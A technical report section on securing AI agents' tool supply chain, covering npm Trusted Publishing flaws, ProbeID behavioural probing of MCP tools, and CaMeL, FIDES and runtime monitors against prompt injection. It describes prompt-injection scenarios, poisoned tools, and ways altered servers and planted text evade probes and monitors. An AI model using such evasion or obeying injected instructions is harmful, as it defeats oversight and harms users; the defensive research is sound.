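### How npm's publishing system trusted the wrong repository

Trusted Publishing was supposed to remove a common weakness, the long-lived password that software uses to upload a developer's packages. The developer instead tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token. npm exchanges the token for permission to publish, which expires within minutes.

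*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that npm's Trusted Publishing system identified each repository by its name and its owner's name. If the developer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could often claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package. The signatures worked correctly throughout. GitHub's tokens included permanent ID numbers that would have revealed the change, but npm didn't check them.

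Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages at risk, which together had over a million downloads a month. They confirmed the flaw using their own package and repositories. A malicious release would also have had a valid build record naming the attacker's repository. Because that repository would have taken over the trusted name, a user who compared names would have seen the one they expected. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

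Li and Gao found the same weakness in MCP catalogues a year earlier. In April, GitHub (2026) warned of the general problem, that the new owner of a recycled name could gain access to cloud accounts that trusted its previous owner. GitHub added permanent IDs to the identity field that cloud services check, and repositories created after 18 June get them automatically.

The npm fix took longer. Zorz reports that Bloom disclosed the flaw on 6 June and that GitHub confirmed it three days later and announced the change on 2 October. A publishing arrangement now expires if nobody uses it successfully within 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether this protects arrangements that developers had used before the change.

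ToolHive might have a similar weakness. In Stacklok's published example, the registry identifies the expected repository by its web address and lists no permanent ID. If a developer abandoned that address and an attacker claimed it, comparing addresses alone would not reveal the new owner. The attacker would still have to get a new image to ToolHive's users.

### Valid records for malicious releases

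Attackers can also misuse a repository that still belongs to its rightful owner. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published more than 30 malicious npm packages under Red Hat's name. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and put a fake release workflow on temporary branches (separate copies of the code within a repository). npm then gave the workflow permission to publish. The packages contained a worm that stole credentials, and all of them had valid build records.

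Red Hat's project had protections on its main branch, but the attacker never touched that branch. A rule that allowed releases only from the main branch would probably have blocked this route. Users should therefore also check which branch a release came from. Stacklok's example for ToolHive lists the repository and workflow file but not the branch, so a fake workflow with the right filename on another branch might pass.

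Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another case from September in which a compromised npm package had valid provenance. Build records can still expose a package built from the wrong source and help investigators identify which workflow produced a malicious release. But a registry should not show users a "verified" badge just because a record exists. The badge would be more useful if it stated what the registry had checked.

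Users also can't be expected to inspect these records themselves. Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting their dependencies. At that rate, the host has to check the records and refuse packages that fail.

### Remote servers and attested hardware

These checks work best when the user has a copy of the program. With a remote server, the user can check the operator's web address and, under MCPS, the signature on each reply. Neither shows whether the server is running the code the operator published, even if that code has a good build record.

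A company that runs an MCP server itself knows which version is running, because it installed that version. Errico and colleagues recommend that companies run approved servers on central infrastructure, where employees' agents can reach them over the network. Companies can't do this for a service such as Gmail, which only Google can run.

Attested hardware could give users evidence about a server that someone else runs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The check would go roughly like this:

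1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads it into the protected area.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the chip's maker has vouched for.
3. The user's client checks the signature and compares the hash with a release in a public log.
4. If they match, the client opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, and sends its data.

The hash means little unless a reproducible build or a trustworthy build record connects it to source code that someone has reviewed. With the log, an operator could not quietly switch to an unlisted version, because its hash would not match any in the log.

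Attestation also covers only the program inside the protected area. If that program sends a contract to an ordinary database or another company, the user must trust whoever runs those systems. Attesting an MCP server for Gmail, for example, would provide no evidence about the rest of Gmail. A flaw in the processor could also let the operator read the data or fake the evidence.

Jamshidi and colleagues say their system would need extra protections against a compromised machine, including remote attestation. They also warn that designs built on protected hardware may be hard to scale and to deploy across different systems. The MCP specification doesn't require remote servers to provide attestation, so a client that insisted on it today would have to refuse nearly all of them.

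## ProbeID and detecting a tool that has changed since approval

Signatures and public logs can establish which release of a server a company approved, but they can't guarantee that the server will keep behaving the same way. Even if its version number stays the same, the packages it depends on may change, or a web service it uses may start returning different answers. ProbeID, a research system published in October 2026, looks for such changes by sending test inputs to a tool and comparing its answers with those recorded at approval.

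### Pinned servers that changed anyway

In November 2026 the security company Corelight described an MCP server on an administrator's workstation that was set to run one fixed release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the outside packages its code relies on, although nobody had changed its settings. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version, including its cryptography library and the MCP software kit itself.

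The cause was the program that launched the server. It fetched the right release but skipped the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. Instead, it chose dependency versions from PyPI again each time it rebuilt the server's environment. If an attacker had taken over one of those packages for even an hour, a rebuild in that hour could have installed the attacker's code. The MCP servers on that workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

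Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build.

Freezing a server prevents this. Corelight installed five servers once from their lock files, launched them directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, their installed packages never changed. But a frozen server doesn't get security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Someone has to keep checking frozen servers for vulnerabilities. Corelight's James Lagermann does this every night for the servers he maintains.

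### Eleven weeks of repeated tests

Corelight counted changed packages, but a changed package may not change what a tool does. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured changes in the tools' answers. They ran 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions, recorded how 59 tools responded to test inputs, and sent the same inputs again 11 times over 11 weeks. Seven tools changed, meaning that their answers shifted by more than they had varied between repeated calls at the start.

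| Tools | What changed | Would a lock file have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecasts and air quality | No |
| A tool that recommends AWS documentation | Its recommendations, slightly after a day and completely after 55 days | No |
| Two file tools and one on a demonstration server | The wording of error messages, after a reinstall | Probably |

None of these changes is evidence of an attack, and a weather tool's forecast is supposed to change. The three error messages changed for the same kind of reason as Corelight's drift. The servers' software kit accepts a wide range of versions of an input-checking library, so a reinstall could pick a different one. The change in the documentation tool is harder to guard against because it apparently happened in the service the tool queries, so freezing the local code would not have prevented it.

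An eighth apparent change occurred because someone had renamed a folder on the researchers' own computer, which altered a file server's list of the directories it could open. Chen and colleagues left it out of their count, but an automatic check could have raised a false alarm.

### What a hash of the description misses

Some software pins a tool's definition by storing a hash of it at approval and comparing that hash with those of later versions. Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, includes functions for this. In its source code, which Socket reproduces, the hash covers the tool's description, title and input schema, so a poisoned description added after approval would change the hash.

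According to *Same Name, Different Server*, half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, two in five silently, and 370 had moved to a different web host under the same name. Bharti (2026) found in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* that only 3.3% of all servers in the official registry changed their short registry description within 30 days. Bharti recommends checking a description again whenever its hash changes. Concentrating on servers with a history of changes works badly because few servers have one. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of the later description changes among servers already known.

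But the hash doesn't cover the code that answers a call. A temperature converter can start returning wrong values while its description and inputs stay the same, and the hash will still match. When Chen and colleagues gave several tools the same definition but different behaviour, choosing one by its hash was no better than guessing. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which describes a system that checks calls against an approved contract, also acknowledges that a tool can keep its name, inputs and read-only label while the software behind it starts writing records.

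### Replaying a secret sample

ProbeID covers two situations. A server may have changed behind a name the user trusts, or a registry may contain copycats, which have the same description as the genuine tool but do something different. The check works like this:

1. When someone approves a tool, ProbeID uses its input schema to generate valid test inputs, called probes. They include extreme values and different combinations of optional fields.
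2. It sends the probes to the approved tool and stores the answers, leaving out details such as timestamps and request numbers.
3. Before an agent uses the tool, ProbeID secretly picks a random sample of the stored probes and sends them to every candidate.
4. It scores each answer from 0 (the same as the stored one) to 1 (completely different) and averages the scores for each candidate.
5. It chooses the candidate with the lowest average. If even that average is too high, or the next one is nearly as low, it refuses to decide.

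With only one candidate, ProbeID has no second average to compare, so it checks only whether that candidate's average is low enough. If ProbeID refuses, the host can run another check or choose by description, but ProbeID's guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

The sample has to be secret because an altered tool could otherwise answer the probes correctly and everything else incorrectly. If an altered tool answers 90% of inputs correctly, the chance that 16 random probes all fall within that 90% is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so ProbeID should detect the change about 81% of the time. In a live test with 16 probes, it identified the genuine tool in 84% of trials. When the altered tool had access to the probes in advance, ProbeID never distinguished the two.

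### How many probes are enough

Chen and colleagues calculate how many probes ProbeID needs to pick out the genuine tool. Their result assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that the probes are random and independent. The number of probes must satisfy:

*m > (2/γ²) · ln(2N/δ)*

- *m* is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- *N* is the number of candidates, including the genuine tool.
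- *δ* is the highest acceptable probability of choosing a wrong tool.
- *γ* is the margin, the gap between the average score of the closest wrong tool and that of the genuine tool, measured over all possible probes.
- *ln* is the natural logarithm.

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. The chance that the average over *m* probes differs from the true average by *ε* or more is at most *2e^(−2mε²)*. With *N* candidates, the chance that at least one average is that far off is at most *N* times that bound. The genuine tool keeps the lowest average as long as every average is off by less than half the margin. Setting *ε* to *γ/2* and the bound for all *N* candidates to *δ* gives the formula.

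Take a margin of 0.5, which could mean that the genuine tool always repeats its stored answers and a copycat gets half of them completely wrong. For a 5% risk of error and nine candidates:

*(2/0.5²) × ln(2 × 9/0.05) = 8 × ln(360) ≈ 47.1*

So 48 probes are enough for 9 candidates. With 90 candidates the result is about 65.5, which rounds up to 66 probes. Ten times as many candidates require only 18 more probes each, because *N* is inside the logarithm. The total number of calls still rises from 432 to 5,940, since every candidate has to answer every probe.

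The margin matters far more. If it falls to 0.1, nine candidates need 1,178 probes each. A user also can't know the margin of a change that nobody has seen yet. If no probe can reveal the change, the margin is zero and no number of probes will be enough.

These numbers apply when ProbeID always picks the lowest average. The version that can refuse needs four times as many probes to guarantee a decision (189 in the first example). But its chance of choosing a wrong tool stays at or below 5% even if the margin is smaller than expected, because it usually refuses instead.

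### Picking out copycats

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on recorded answers from real web services. They gave each genuine tool up to eight copycats, which had the same description but returned altered values or left out a field. With eight copycats and at most 12 probes, ProbeID chose the genuine tool in 95.6% of 450 cases. Methods that choose by description were right in 11%, the same as guessing among nine tools. Whenever ProbeID chose wrongly, at least one copycat's answers looked the same as the genuine tool's after the clean-up.

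This is good evidence for testing behaviour but not for ProbeID's scoring method, because checking whether two answers were identical worked equally well. In a related test with four copycats, a crude comparison of the answers' type and length was right 92.7% of the time, against 95.2% for ProbeID, so most of the copycats were easy to spot.

The 95.6% also depends on making ProbeID decide every case. When the researchers rescored the same 450 cases with cautious thresholds based on their theory, a dozen probes were too few to decide most of them. ProbeID decided only 69, all correctly, but a host that refused the other 85% would not be very useful.

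### Altered tools in an agent's work

A second experiment used 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, which tests agents on live MCP servers. The tasks used four servers, for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced these servers with altered versions under the same names. They later sent the agent's calls to the genuine servers to find out which answers had been wrong. They counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong answer.

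| Result with altered servers | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Wrong answers among the calls they could check | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

ProbeID made no refusals in 269 checks of the genuine servers. The number of tainted tasks was the same in every repeat of the experiment, but the test was small, with 16 tasks on four servers.

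The benchmark recorded every task as a success, with or without the altered servers. Companies that judge an agent only by whether it finishes its work could easily miss this kind of tampering.

All the remaining wrong answers came from two altered tools that passed every check. One calculates a property of a matrix (a grid of numbers) that the agent has already stored. ProbeID's probes named matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine and altered tools both returned a message that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool converts several measurements at once. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a type of conversion that the researchers had altered. Repeating those probes could not have revealed either change. A developer who knew the first tool could have written a test that stored a matrix before requesting the property.

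Each check with ProbeID's usual scoring took about 500 probes. The simpler test for identical answers did about as well with at most 32 probes per check. It left eight tasks tainted and needed 8,412 probe calls in total, compared with 126,428 for the usual scoring. A wrong conversion changes only one field in a longer answer, so ProbeID gives it a low score and needs many probes to confirm the change, while the simpler test counts the whole answer as different.

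That advantage disappears when a tool's answers vary for harmless reasons. In another experiment, the researchers added ten changing fields that ProbeID's clean-up didn't recognise. The test for identical answers then chose correctly only 8% of the time, compared with 95% for ProbeID's usual scoring. A host would therefore have to choose between the methods based on how much a tool's answers normally vary.

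### Rare changes and legitimate updates

Chen and colleagues also tested ProbeID on 38 read-only tools across eight servers, using rules and alterations they had set in advance. ProbeID reliably caught large changes. But when an alteration affected only one input in 20, ProbeID missed it on 14 of 22 local tools, even with 512 probes.

A stricter rule, which the researchers added after seeing these results, caught those rare changes too. It also rejected every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers, such as one that added a field. ProbeID can detect a difference but can't distinguish a repair from an attack, so someone has to review the update and record new answers.

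Noisy tools, slow tools and large answers can also make changes hard to detect. On the noisiest weather tool, the original rule accepted a replacement that altered every answer, because the genuine answers already varied so much. A full check of a weather tool took about four minutes with only 96 probes. When one field was altered among 40 records, the margin was only 0.002, far too small for ProbeID to make a decision.

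The researchers also applied the test for identical answers to their eleven-week census, with up to 32 probes per tool. It flagged three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had only one recorded probe each, which is too few for the test to flag a tool.

### Changes that never reach an answer

ProbeID works only if the tool was benign when it was approved. If the tool was already malicious, its stored answers become the standard for later checks. The fake trading servers were malicious from the start, so ProbeID could not have exposed them.

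Tools with memory need special handling because their answers depend on earlier calls. Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID on a counter that adds one on each call and an altered version that adds two. When every test used the same session, even the genuine counter no longer matched its stored answers, and ProbeID gave no verdict in any of the 30 trials. When each test started in a fresh sandbox, ProbeID identified the genuine counter every time. The formula for the number of probes still doesn't apply, because calls within one session aren't independent.

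Another reason to sandbox tools that change things is that each probe runs the tool. Probing a mail server on a live account could send hundreds of emails. In a sandbox, ProbeID caught an altered database tool that ignored attempts to overwrite existing data, because a later read returned the old value. For a remote service, the operator would have to provide a safe test account.

ProbeID would not have caught the Postmark theft even with such an account. After sending an email, the malicious version could give the same answer as the clean version, because the answer need not mention the extra recipient. Chen and colleagues say that a tool that leaks data while giving the same answers will pass.

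An attacker might also learn to recognise the tests. The altered tools in these experiments treated probes like any other call, but the operator of a remote server could watch for a burst of odd requests and answer those honestly. The agent experiment used all the stored probes at every check, so an observant operator could have learned the whole set. The researchers' guarantee does not cover an attacker who sees the probes and adapts.

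*TrustShiftProbe* (2026), a study of rug pulls, presents a defence called SHIELD that monitors ordinary calls instead of sending tests that a server could recognise. SHIELD looks for departures from the server's earlier behaviour and needs no trusted set of answers. In tests with six leading agents, it reduced attacks that deceived the agent. When a server stopped doing its job, SHIELD could detect the failure but not prevent it. The researchers have not yet tested it against attackers who change a server's behaviour gradually so that it does not stand out from recent history.

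## CaMeL, FIDES and proofs about agents whose steps are not known in advance

ProbeID can only sample what a tool does. A mathematical proof would cover every case, but engineers usually write such proofs for programs whose possible steps they can list in advance. An agent's model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, users state their goals in plain language, and people add or change tools between tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, adds that the randomness of language models breaks assumptions behind classical methods.

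Checking every sequence of steps separately isn't practical. An agent that makes ten calls, choosing from three tools each time, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. With a fourth tool, it has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. These counts ignore the arguments, and a tool that accepts free text has a practically unlimited number of possible inputs.

Errico and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prove that an agent always behaves correctly. They suggest proving that narrower rules, such as limits on where data may go, hold whatever the agent does. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, enforce such rules to protect agents from prompt injection.

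### A rule that holds for every sequence

Suppose a support manager asks an agent to read a new ticket, look up the order it mentions in the company's database, and email the delivery date to a colleague, Dana. The agent has one tool for each job. The customer who wrote the ticket has hidden an instruction in it to email other customers' records to an outside address.

CaMeL and FIDES both attach labels to data. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people who may read both may read the result. If *R(x)* is the set of people who may read *x*, then:

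*R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)*

For example, if Dana, Omar and the customer may read the ticket, and Dana, Omar and Priya may read the order, then only Dana and Omar may read a message based on both.

The company can now set a rule for email. The software sends a message only if:

- the decision to send it and the recipients' addresses came from trusted data, and
- every recipient may read the contents.

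The software checks the rule each time the agent tries to send an email, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. After a tool reads and labels data, each later step either combines data, which makes the label at least as strict, or sends data, which requires a check. So if the tools label data correctly and no forbidden email has gone out by the fifth call, none will go out on the sixth, whichever tool the agent picks. The same reasoning applies to all 59,049 sequences and any longer ones.

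### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). It would handle the manager's request like this:

1. The planning model reads the request but not the ticket. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that reads the ticket, extracts the order number, looks up the order and emails the date to Dana.
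2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and labels the text as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns the order number.
4. The interpreter looks up the order and labels the result with its source and its permitted readers.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

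The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call tools or instruct the planning model. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return a different order number, and Dana would then get the wrong delivery date. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the ticket, the address would have been labeled untrusted and the policy would have blocked the call.

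CaMeL's protection comes from its design and has no formal proof. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the original CaMeL paper listed this as a limitation to address later. The planning model also has to write the program before it sees any results, so CaMeL is poorly suited to a request such as "do what the ticket asks".

### FIDES plans one step at a time

FIDES lets the model choose each step as it goes but hides untrusted data from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES stores this data in variables. To handle the manager's request, the model would first call the ticket tool. FIDES would then store the ticket's text in a variable and show the model only the variable's name, such as "#read_ticket_0".

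The model would then ask a quarantined model to extract the order number into another variable, and pass that variable to the database tool. An untrusted number selected the order, so FIDES would treat the order as untrusted and hide it. The model would then ask to email the hidden date to Dana. FIDES would send the email because the model has read no untrusted text, which makes its decision count as trusted, and because Dana is allowed to read the contents.

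The model can also read the ticket directly. From then on, FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks the email. This stops the attack even if the model follows the hidden instruction, but it also stops a harmless email to Dana.

When the model needs to know something about the ticket, FIDES compromises by letting the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ticket requests a refund. An attacker may be able to influence the answer but can't fit an instruction into it, so a company may decide to let the agent act on the answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

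FIDES has a formal guarantee called *explicit secrecy*, which means that the steps an agent has taken never copy a secret into a public place. Let *g* be the combined effect of those steps on stored data. If two sets of data, *d₁* and *d₂*, differ only in their secrets, then *g(d₁)* and *g(d₂)* must look the same to someone who can see only public data.

The guarantee does not cover what someone can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If an agent emails a business partner only when a customer is in debt, the email's arrival reveals the debt even if its text contains nothing secret. Aun and colleagues proved a stricter property, noninterference, for the requests of a single tool under germline execution. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too strict for a whole agent, because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use tools with publicly visible effects.

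### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without rule checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. So the checks provide the security, while the hidden variables mainly help the agent complete tasks despite the checks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

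| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks. The unprotected agent completes an average of 84% of tasks across the four groups, while FIDES completes 50%. Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

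Some of the loss is deliberate. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. FIDES can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one, so it blocks the payment. In other cases, GPT-4o mixed up variable names.

Reports differ on how well CaMeL completes tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls the loss of completed tasks "comparatively modest". When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed only 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They didn't test an unprotected agent, so the security rules may not have caused all the failures. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. CaMeL also takes longer, partly because it writes whole programs. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly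 slower than lightweight defences that filter text or adjust the prompt.

### Fewer approvals with PRUDENTIA

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to systems like FIDES, because a careful company would have a person approve each consequential action by an unprotected agent. They therefore count the tasks an agent can finish without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks this way, and FIDES finished 50.1%.

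Their own system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and completed 59.1% of the tasks. It shows the model the labels and rules so the model can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With the newer o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of the tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37.

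The comparison is reasonable for companies that require approvals, but less relevant to a product such as Claude Code, where an automated reviewer now replaces most of them. The results also assume that people approve harmless actions and stop malicious ones, but most testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through. Endorsement could make such a mistake worse, because a user who endorses a poisoned email turns all its instructions into trusted data.

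### Checking a whole plan before it runs

Some rules are about the order of events, which labels don't record. For example, a company may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, or require the agent to resolve every incident ticket it opens. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules, with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until".

CaMeL checks each call separately, but its plan exists before the first call. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this to check the whole plan in advance. It turns the program into a diagram of possible states, and a program called a model checker examines every path through it. A rule for the email to Dana could be:

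*AG(send_email → recipient_trusted)*

*AG* means "at every point on every path". If a plan takes the recipient's address from the ticket, the model checker finds the path that breaks the rule, and CaMeLoT asks the planning model to repair the plan. A rule can also require something to happen:

*AG(open_ticket → AF(resolve_ticket or escalate_ticket))*

*AF* means "eventually, on every path", so this rule rejects a plan that opens a ticket and forgets about it.

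To keep the diagram finite, CaMeLoT treats a loop as able to repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan because of a path the program would never take. It also can't check facts known only during the run, such as who currently has access to a shared file. It fully reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies, and CaMeL still has to enforce the rest.

In a test on security analyst tasks, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers wrote the plans and deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows what temporal rules add but not how often an agent would break them.

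### Monitoring an agent as it works

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, considers it impractical for now to verify in advance a whole system that contains a language model. As a complement, it recommends run-time verification, in which a monitor checks the system's actions against formal rules. Such monitoring also works for agents that don't write a plan first.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor on recorded agent sessions. The monitor checked five general rules, such as requiring approval before a deletion or a payment. On AgentDojo, it flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless sessions, which is too many to let it block calls automatically.

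The main problem was that the user in AgentDojo's recordings sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action, whatever had come before it. In banking, they caught 97.4% of the attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the harmless sessions.

A more specific rule worked better. For every payee *p*:

*transfer(p) → p appeared earlier in the account records*

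Compared with the general rule on payments, this cut false alarms in the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could get around it by planting one line of text that looked like an account record. In 94% of the 403 sessions the monitor had flagged, that line made it accept the attacker's account. The researchers fixed this by counting a payee as known only if a lookup by the agent had returned the name. The planted line then stopped working, and the monitor caught as many attacks as before. The fix assumes that the lookup tool returns truthful data, which a user can't assume of a stranger's MCP server.

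These were replays, so the monitor didn't block anything. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. Kekatos and colleagues suggest recording twelve facts about each event, including its time, the source of the data and any approval it relied on. None of the three attack collections they examined recorded real times, so they wrote their own logs to test rules such as "consent expires after 24 hours".

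*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which applies temporal rules while the model is writing its next tool call, so that the call can't break them. In the paper's tests, agents followed the rules every time and did no harm. That is a much better result than the monitor's, but it depends on having the right rules, because an agent that follows every rule can still do damage that nobody thought to forbid.

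### Certifying how an agent chooses its tools

A data-flow rule can keep an agent from leaking an order, but the agent may still choose the wrong tool to look it up. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) measures this choice statistically. Its method, LLMCert-T, simulates an open registry to which strangers keep adding misleading tools.

Each trial starts with a user's request and a pool of 300 ordinary tools. A language model adds five misleading ones, which may be near-copies of a real tool or carry labels such as "[official]". Search software shortlists ten tools, and the model being tested picks one. The first model then receives the choice and writes five new tools for the next round. The trial counts as a success only if the model being tested picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

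LLMCert-T then calculates the highest success rate that fits the results with 95% confidence. If *s* of *n* trials succeed, this is the value of *p* for which:

*P(X ≤ s) = 0.05*

Here *X* is the number of successes in *n* trials when each succeeds with probability *p*. For example, if 180 of 1,000 trials succeeded, the bound would be about 0.20.

The researchers tested four small open-weight models, which chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time when nobody had added misleading ones. The upper bound fell to about 0.20 in the two hardest tests, one with tools that looked more authoritative than the real ones and the other with near-copies crowding the shortlist. Requiring ten correct choices in a row is strict, but one model's bounds were already 0.50 and 0.55 after a single round. In one trial, a model chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]", which did nothing, over a working booking tool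 in nine of ten rounds.

Ensuring that the search shortlist included a suitable tool raised the bound only to 0.43 in the test with authoritative-looking tools. None of five existing defences raised it above 0.45 in either of the two hardest tests.

The word "certification" could mislead, because an upper bound can show that an agent is unreliable, but showing that it is safe would require a lower bound. The result also applies only to the simulated mix of tools, and current leading models may choose better than the small ones in the study. Even if an agent chose perfectly, the tool might no longer behave as it did when it was approved, which is the problem ProbeID's statistical bound addresses. Chen and colleagues leave combining the two bounds as an open problem.

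### Adding a fourth tool

Suppose the company now gives the support agent a tool that adds notes to tickets. With CaMeL or FIDES, someone has to decide how to label what the new tool returns and when the agent may call it, but nobody has to check each of the over a million possible sequences of ten calls. Customers can read the notes, so the rule for calling the tool should keep other customers' orders out of them.

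The ticket-reading tool also needs another review, because tickets used to contain only what customers wrote and may now also contain data that the agent copied from the database. FIDES's formal model allows for this by recording what each tool reads from and writes to shared storage, but someone has to update that record. The rules for the database and email tools can stay as they are.

Errico and colleagues want three things from formal methods for agents: the ability to check tools separately and then combine them, light checks that run continuously during development, and security rules that still hold when MCP itself changes. None of these systems was designed to meet that list, so the table is an inference from their designs.

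| System | What a new tool requires | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and FIDES | Labels and rules for the tool, and a review of tools that share its data | Before each tool call |
| CaMeLoT | The same, plus the names of the tool's arguments | Before each plan runs |
| Run-time monitor | A decision about which rules apply to the tool | At each recorded action |
| LLMCert-T | A new set of trials | Before deployment |

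CaMeL and FIDES come closest to the first aim, because their rules mostly concern one tool at a time. They do less for the second, because Errico and colleagues want to catch violations before anyone uses the agent. CaMeLoT checks earlier, but it has no plan to check until a user makes a request. LLMCert-T can run before deployment, but its 1,000 trials of ten rounds each are a lot to repeat whenever a registry gains a tool.

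The rules should still work after most changes to MCP, because they refer to data and tool calls, not message formats. Removing the handshake in July 2026, for example, would not have affected the rule about email. But the enforcing software has to monitor every route by which data reaches the model. MCP servers can also supply files and prompt templates, which the software would miss if it labelled only the results of tool calls.

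### Who writes the rules, and what the proofs assume

For the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues wrote the labels and rules themselves. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company doesn't know which data the next attack will use, so it would have to distrust more of its data, which would probably block more tasks than in the tests.

CaMeL needs someone to write its policies in Python. In CaMeLoT, a language model can help by proposing rules based on the user's request. The model must choose from ten fixed forms, and ordinary software rejects any rule that names an unknown tool. Small mistakes in such definitions can let attacks through. Kekatos and colleagues used the letters "ack" to recognise approvals, but these also matched unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of attacks caught from 61.6% to 70.1%.

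The proofs also assume that the tools are not malicious. Kolluri and colleagues say that CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all treat the tools' code as trusted, and that tool poisoning is outside their scope. If the mail server's description contained an instruction to copy every message to the server's author, the planning model would treat it as trusted. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, a trusted decision was enough to send an email, so the email to Dana would also have gone to the server's author. The rule about permitted readers could still stop that copy.

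Hidden code can also make the labels wrong. Aun and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES label a tool's reply mainly by which tool it came from and what the agent sent in that call. A malicious database server could store a confidential order and include it in a later reply about something public. In one of their tests, CaMeL labelled such a reply public. Germline execution can supply CaMeL and FIDES with labels that also cover stored data, which would fix this problem for local servers.

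The fake Postmark server would have passed FIDES's checks. In the formal model, an email goes only to the recipients named in the call, so FIDES would have approved the message to Dana. The server would then have added its own recipient. The proof would still have been correct, because it covers only tools that behave as modeled.
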